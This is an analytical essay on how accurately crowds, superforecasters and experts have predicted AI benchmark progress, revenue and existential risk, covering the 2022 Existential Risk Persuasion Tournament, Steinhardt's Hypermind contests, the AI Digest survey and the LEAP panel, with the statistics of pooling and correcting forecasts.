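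Questions that resolve ahead of schedule can make accurate forecasters look wrong. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 AI developments a 10% chance of happening by 2035, and ten do happen, for an average Brier score of 0.09. If four of them happen by 2026, an analyst who looks only at resolved questions that year will see four 10% forecasts that all resolved yes, with an average score of 0.81. The forecasters will seem to have badly underestimated AI progress because the other 96 questions are still open.

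*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) looks for this effect in 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 of them (1.7%) had resolved before a scheduled date that was still in the future when the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve. An analyst can avoid the problem by including only questions whose scheduled date has passed, whatever the answer.

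The early AI questions suggest that forecasters had, if anything, expected events too soon, but the resolved questions alone could give the misleading impression that they had underestimated the pace of AI. Of 41 questions that asked when something would happen, seven had resolved by the time of the analysis, six of them sooner than forecasters expected. But forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then, with probabilities that added up to at least 5.75. Only four of the 11 had happened, although one of the others arguably should have counted.

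Long-range forecasts are especially scarce. The resolved yes-or-no questions in that early set typically covered about 77 days, and none covered more than a year. In March 2023 Metaculus had 199 questions in its artificial intelligence category, scheduled to resolve an average of 30 years after publication. Across the whole site, analysts could score forecasts made five years before resolution for only eight questions. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about either rule over the periods that matter most for AI risk.

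### Who makes the forecasts

The crowd behind a combined forecast varies greatly from question to question. Early questions in Metaculus's dedicated AI section typically had 12 forecasts a quarter of the way through their lifetimes, compared with 39 for AI questions on the main site. Contests can also change the crowd quickly. According to Metaculus, one contest in early 2025 drew more than 3,000 forecasters and another drew more than 17,000. The participants now include AI systems, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the best of these roughly tied with professional forecasters.

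More participation doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Decker found that prediction markets with more money in them were not generally more accurate, though traders may put more money into questions that are harder to predict.

Leaderboards are a poor measure of skill. One of the rankings that Metaculus introduced in November 2023 adds up each person's scores, so it rewards forecasting on many questions as well as accuracy. To weight forecasters properly, an analyst needs each person's forecasts and the dates they were made.

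Researchers have obtained such data. The study of early resolution used 435,259 individual forecasts by 12,795 people, which were all the forecasts available for resolved yes-or-no questions in August 2024. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* recalculated the Community Prediction using only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records. With data like these, an analyst can test how almost any pooling rule would have worked at the time, provided the weights use only questions that had already resolved.

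AI questions have too few forecasts per person. The 2,052 people in Metaculus's 2023 analysis made an average of about five forecasts each on the yes-or-no questions, counting every update to an earlier forecast, so hardly any of them could have built up a useful track record on AI alone. Weights for AI questions would have to come mainly from people's accuracy on other subjects, but in Budescu and Chen's study, skill often failed to carry over even from forecasting inflation to forecasting economic growth.

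## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first resolved questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the only large record of the same people forecasting both near-term AI developments and the chance of human extinction. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether people who were right about AI in the short run hold different views about its dangers. They can't do this with data from the public platforms.

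### How the tournament worked

Shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and short-run events that reveal much about long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Institute's tournament had 172 questions, with dates from 2024 to 2100, so that researchers could compare people's short-run accuracy with their accuracy over several decades.

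The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before settling their answers.

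The Institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons. It couldn't wait for outcomes after 2030, so for those dates it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

### The long-run estimates

Hadshar gives the following medians for AI. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
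|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Proportionally, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

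The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. It adds that the groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of each person's AI estimate may therefore reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is.

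Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times.

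The Institute reports medians rather than means, which makes a huge difference for risks this small. The superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2030 had a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Probabilities with that standard deviation must have a mean above 0.06%, which is more than 600 times the median. Nearly all of that mean comes from a few people with high estimates.

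The wording of a question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An Institute staff member, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but nobody had tested this at the time.

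The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, or how to assign 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who only had to decide where to spend the next dollar could have done so without choosing between the groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

### Why the groups did not converge

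Avital Morris explains in a post written with the Institute that even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, although its researchers had expected discussion to bring the estimates together.

Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented under the announcement described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply. Motivation had faded by the time the superforecasters and experts met. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

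Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This would make sense if people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proven wrong. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants expected the danger to come late, from systems much more capable than those of the next few years, so the forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

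### What the first 38 questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

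| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but no weighting of the two groups could have corrected the Olympiad forecast. Both groups' forecasts were too low, and any weighted average of them would have fallen between 2.3% and 8.6%.

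Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

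Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

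Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast was about as accurate as a person at the 84th percentile. This is a large gain for a method that needs no track record, though most reasonable averages would also beat individual forecasters.

Two mechanical baselines, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, were harder to beat. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change baseline but did not beat the trend baseline.

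The Institute attributes the baselines' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. If a test contains 30 independent questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 2%, there is a 55% chance that none of the disasters happens. A forecaster who always says 0% would then get a perfect score and beat one who correctly says 2%. A short test full of such questions usually rewards people for ignoring rare risks, which is a serious flaw when the aim is to learn whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

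### Extremising the Olympiad forecast

Extremising makes a forecast worse when the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%, as it was on the Olympiad question. The experts' 8.6% corresponds to odds of 0.094. Extremising by a factor of 2 doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds to 0.0089, or a probability of 0.9%. Since AI did reach gold level, the log-score penalty rises from −ln(0.086) = 2.45 to −ln(0.0088) = 4.74. The same factor would turn the superforecasters' 2.3% into 0.055% and raise their penalty from 3.77 to 7.5.

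The experts' Brier score rises only from 0.84 to 0.98.

One bad result does not prove that extremising was a poor choice. If AI had missed the gold, the adjustment would have reduced the experts' log penalty by 0.08, from 0.09 to 0.01. Because AI won it, the adjustment increased the penalty by 2.28. Extremising an 8.6% forecast by a factor of 2 therefore reduces the average penalty only if such events happen less than about 3.4% of the time. The results on the other AI tests give no reason to think they are that rare. All eight probabilities in the table are below 50%, so extremising would have made every one of them worse.

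### Near-term accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 38 questions to examine whether accurate forecasters worry more or less about AI. It split participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of various risks by 2100. It also found that the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

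This largely determines what moderate performance weights would do to the combined estimate. Suppose an analyst gives each of n forecasters a weight of (1 + cz)/n, where z is the number of standard deviations by which that person's accuracy exceeds the average. The weighted average of everyone's log-odds is then

L + c × r × s,

where L is the unweighted average, s is the standard deviation of the log-odds, and r is the correlation between accuracy and log-odds. If r is zero, the weights change nothing, whatever the value of c.

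If c is 0.5, a forecaster one standard deviation above average gets 1.5 times the normal weight. A plausible value for s is 2, about the distance between the two groups' medians for AI extinction by 2100. Even a correlation of 0.1 would then move the average log-odds by only 0.1, changing a combined estimate of 1% to 1.1%.

Steeper weights can move the estimate further, but mostly by luck. If the analyst keeps only the five most accurate people and accuracy has no link to risk estimates, those five are effectively a random draw. With s at 2, the standard error of their average log-odds is 2/√5 ≈ 0.9, and a shift of that size raises or lowers the odds by a factor of about 2.4. Another set of 38 questions could produce a different top five and move the estimate the other way.

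A measured correlation near zero doesn't rule out a modest link, because noise in the accuracy scores pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If skill accounted for a third of the variation in scores, as in the earlier example with 25 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.17. With 110 people, roughly the number left after the dropouts, a standard significance test would fail to detect it more than half the time. Even with such a link, weights based on the same scores would have little effect, moving a 1% estimate to about 1.2%. The analyst would need a longer record to make better use of the link.

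More questions of the same type might not help, because worried and unworried forecasters give similar answers to many of them. On 45 shorter-run indicators, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts. As Morris points out, if both sides expect the same results in 2030, learning those results will not show who is right about 2100. For example, if both sides give some AI development a 20% chance, they get the same score whether or not it happens.

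The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two sides are equally reliable about extinction. It mainly shows that these questions could not distinguish them. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that AI risk is too unlike past events for any numerical estimate to be well enough justified to guide policy. The tournament has neither refuted that view nor ruled out that better-chosen near-term questions could separate the two sides.

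### Weighting by the AI questions alone

An analyst could reasonably weight people only by their forecasts about AI, ignoring those about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Skill often fails to carry over between subjects, as in Budescu and Chen's study, so accuracy on climate technology may be weak evidence of good judgment on AI. The AI questions also bear on one of the main points in dispute, since participants who gave low estimates of AI risk often argued that sufficiently advanced systems would not arrive in time.

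For each of the four AI outcomes in the table, the experts gave a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. An analyst who began with equal trust in the two groups and then weighted them by these odds would raise the linear pool of their medians for AI extinction by 2100 from 1.7% to almost 3%.

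But the four outcomes were probably far from independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and that alone could explain all four. If together they provide only as much evidence as one typical result, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, and the pool gives 2.3%. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the outcomes had in common, which can't be determined from four questions.

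The experts may also have led because they tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. That tendency would have helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts, which matches the results. If so, the AI experts' forecasts about the speed of AI progress deserve more weight only while progress is faster than expected.

Being reliably better at predicting AI capabilities helps with only part of an extinction forecast. Participants also disagreed about whether advanced AI would have harmful aims, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and whether it could overcome the practical difficulties of killing everyone. A score on MATH doesn't test any of these judgments. By the superforecasters' own conditional estimates, their median extinction forecast would have risen to only 1%, half the experts' unconditional 2%, even if their error on AI progress had convinced them that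 artificial general intelligence was certain to arrive by 2070.

It is also doubtful that the expert group represents AI experts in general. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes existential risk unusually seriously. Giving the expert group more weight would partly mean giving the movement's views more weight.

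Experts did better on the AI questions, superforecasters did better on the climate questions, and neither group did better on the full set. An analyst who picks a subset after seeing these results can therefore get whichever answer they prefer. To avoid this, they could fix the weighting rule before the next large group of questions resolves in 2030, then test it on those outcomes.

One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions due that year cover spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the software industry's share of the US economy. The Institute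 plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

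## Forecasts of AI test results and adoption, 2021 to 2026

AI developers publish new test scores every few weeks, so a question about the best score on a test by the end of the year resolves quickly. A few years of such questions can show how groups of forecasters err and whether one year's errors help predict the next year's.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest on four AI tests. Forecasters on Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

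*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The crowd forecast that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd forecast 57.1% and AI reached 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the crowd's distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool the system.

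The forecasts had looked bold at the time. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected AI to pass 50% on MATH by 2025, but AI passed that mark three years early. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have greatly changed the outcome.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast 2026 MATH scores using software without this limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

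In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his forecasts for the second year and published his reasons. The results in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which he places at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information and had seen the previous year's miss. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution.

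Based on two questions, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus.

His published reasons could also be checked. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, though he had expected only some of them to, and he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

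### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey of AI forecasts. For 2025 it recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which it wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

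| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
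| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was close on two of the tests, too high on one and too low on two. Although the crowd expected fast progress, it underestimated revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. It overestimated public concern, which was less than a third of the forecast.

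The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast of people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled out in the combined median.

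AI Digest also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings. Under a framework published in 2023, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

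A model would qualify for the third rating if it helped an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known type of threat. Forecasters got this rating wrong partly because many of them argued that the first was unlikely and overlooked how much AI might help beginners.

The median forecast for persuasion, the fourth area, was 40%. OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the question. A developer controls both its ratings and the rules behind them, so anyone forecasting a rating is partly forecasting what the company will decide to measure and disclose. Some respondents had lowered their estimates because they expected OpenAI to play down its risks.

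Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher AI test results, but the second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Weighting people by their views on the long-run pace of AI would have done little to improve accuracy that year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

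The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans roughly monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The panel had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

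Each wave has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, and the Institute adds accuracy prizes based on proper scores. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. When forecasting a quantity, participants usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.

The Institute's headline figure is the median of the experts' own medians. For questions with several possible outcomes, it uses the mean so that the probabilities add up to 100%. It weights the experts so that the respondents resemble the people it originally set out to survey, without regard to accuracy. For example, 28% of the experts who answered the first wave had links to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the target group, and weighting reduced their share to 12%. It also raised the share of employees of leading AI companies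 from 8% to 16%. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting made no substantial difference to the results.

They also combine the experts' whole distributions in a linear pool, which allows them to separate two kinds of variation. By the law of total variance,

Var(pool) = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

The first term is the uncertainty that each expert reports, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Across all questions where people could express uncertainty, the two were almost equal, at 49% and 51%.

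The width of a combined range also depends on how the experts' ranges are combined. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. The medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, whereas the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Pooling whole distributions gave a wider range than combining end points, as it did in the Delft panels. Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate method, since a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated.

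Some questions resolve by the panel's own later opinion, so scores on them partly measure how well someone predicts colleagues' opinions. In the first wave, people forecast which of three scenarios for AI progress the panel would say in 2030 best described the world. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the Institute had presented these forecasts of opinion as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the Institute revised its wording.

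### What has resolved so far

Few LEAP questions have formally resolved, but AI systems have already exceeded several forecasts for future dates. In the panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

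These percentages are less precise than they look. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. One lucky solution moves the score by almost 7 percentage points.

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about software tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80%. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the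 survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts came closer but still underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with the panel's own.

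| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey; 53% by the end of 2025 in Todd's account |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
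| GDP and employment | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 were 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. Both were well above the panel's average but still far too low. He did better on METR's measure, forecasting 6 hours. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that GDP and employment would look much the same.

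His ranking of the groups is less well supported than the general finding of underestimation. The superforecasters' forecasts on METR's measure were slightly higher than the experts'. Their median date for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI level with that baseline, ahead of all three medians. Matching the baseline is easier than clearly beating it, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that many panellists expected an early AI win because the test uses a human baseline from 2024 and gives AI systems repeated attempts.

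The company leaders' forecasts are even harder to compare with the rest because they were public statements, made without agreed rules for judging them. Todd found that events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also scored *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, but it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of around $65 billion.

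Scoring December forecasts in October also favours a finding of underestimation, much as early resolution does on Metaculus. A record score can't fall, so by October a forecast may already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high. This timing can't explain a score of 94% on FrontierMath, but it could affect the count of hits and misses.

### Why adding forecasters did not help

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose n forecasters have errors with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

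Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't. With ρ = 0.6 and n = 50, the variance is 0.608σ². An average of k independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/k, so this crowd's average has the same variance as an average of 1/0.608, or about 1.6, independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters are worth | 50 are worth | 339 are worth |
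|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 339 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.6, going from 50 experts to LEAP's 339 barely improves their average forecast. Adding a second group would help much more if it were equally accurate and its shared errors were unrelated to the first group's. An equally weighted average of two such large groups would have a variance of about 0.3σ², half that of either group alone. Superforecasters' and experts' errors on AI tests don't seem to be unrelated, since both groups usually missed in the same direction. Company leaders might be a better complement because their errors tended to go the other way, but nobody has collected their forecasts in a form that allows a proper test.

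Disagreement within a panel doesn't measure the error its members share. The expected spread of individual forecasts around their average depends on (1 − ρ)σ², where σ² is the variance of each forecaster's error and ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Estimating the shared error requires outcomes. Suppose that, over many questions, the error of a panel's average has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 points around that average. Then ρ is roughly 15²/(15² + 12²) = 0.61. An analyst who has kept only the panel's medians can't make this calculation.

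Forecasters probably shared some errors because most were slow to accept that the trend had changed. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. This hedge was reasonable for one person, but if everyone hedges in the same way, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error.

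Survey designers can also create shared errors by giving everyone the same starting figure. LEAP's question about AI-assisted working hours showed people a baseline of 2%. The economists behind that figure later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant a doubling from the baseline shown. If the later figures are comparable, the share actually grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the panel expected too much growth but still forecast too low a level.

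AI Digest's revenue question had a milder version of this problem. Its baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the forecast error came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a single year.

### Correcting for last year's error

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, an analyst could raise their next forecasts by the amount of the last miss, but whether this helps depends on how much of the miss is a lasting bias. Suppose the crowd's error each year is b + s, where b is the same every year and s is a shared error drawn independently each year, with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². Without a correction, the expected squared error is b² + τ². Subtracting last year's error removes b but adds last year's s, so the expected squared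 error becomes 2τ². The full correction therefore helps only if b² is greater than τ².

Subtracting only part of the previous year's average error is safer than subtracting all of it. The best fraction to subtract is b²/(b² + τ²), where b is the bias that persists from year to year and τ is the standard deviation of the error specific to each year. If b and τ are both 10 percentage points, the expected squared error is 200 with no correction, 200 with the full correction and 150 with half of it. If b is only 5 points, the full correction raises the expected squared error from 125 to 200, and the best fraction is a fifth. One year of results can't show how large b is compared with τ.

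Steinhardt's contests provide a small test of correcting a forecast by the crowd's previous error. Log-odds are a sensible unit for the correction because a percentage point matters much more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. In 2022, the crowd's forecasts were too low by 0.47 in log-odds on MMLU and by 1.94 on MATH. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%. Adding 0.47 would have raised it to 81%, much closer to the actual 86.4%. But Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2023 was already slightly above the actual 69.6%, and adding 1.94 would have pushed it above 94%.

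The same corrections can be tried on AI Digest's forecasts for 2025, which came from a different crowd and covered different tests. The table uses the four tests with percentage scores. The first correction is the MMLU miss, and the second is the average of the MMLU and MATH misses, which is 1.20.

| Test | Outcome | Median forecast | With 0.47 added | With 1.20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
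| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 72% | 84% |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 40% | 52% | 69% |
| Average miss, percentage points | | 10.1 | 8.5 | 14.2 |

The small correction improves the forecasts slightly and the larger one makes them worse, but someone in 2022 would have had no good reason to prefer the small one.

An analyst who learned from 2025 would have had the opposite problem in 2026, correcting too little. AI Digest's median forecast for FrontierMath had been almost exactly right, so correcting for its small error would have raised Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 only from 32% to 33%. Correcting for the average error on all four tests would have raised it to 38%. AI had already reached 94% by September.

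Forecasting well in 2025 did not guarantee accurate forecasts in 2026 either. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among AI Digest's 421 participants in 2025. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Forecasts of 2025 revenue were too low by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the forecasts for the end of 2026 by the same factor would raise the superforecasters' from $90 billion to $171 billion and Todd's from $225 billion to $428 billion. This may improve the superforecasters' forecast, but it would make Todd's, which already looks high, much worse, so the right correction depends on the forecaster.

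Forecasters also correct themselves, so adjusting their forecasts for past errors can overcorrect. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, the average superforecaster's estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, and the average expert's by 0.20. Suppose a crowd expects Epoch AI's index to rise by 6 points in a year, and it rises by 14 that year and the next. Adding the missing 8 points to the crowd's second forecast corrects it if the crowd says 6 again, but if the crowd has learned and says 14, the adjusted forecast is 22, which is 8 points too high.

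To avoid this, an analyst would need to know how far off the forecasters were and how they had changed their methods. LEAP could help because it collects written reasons and repeats its questions, which shows how the same people revise their answers. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a correction learned from forecasts of one test will usually have to work for forecasts of another.

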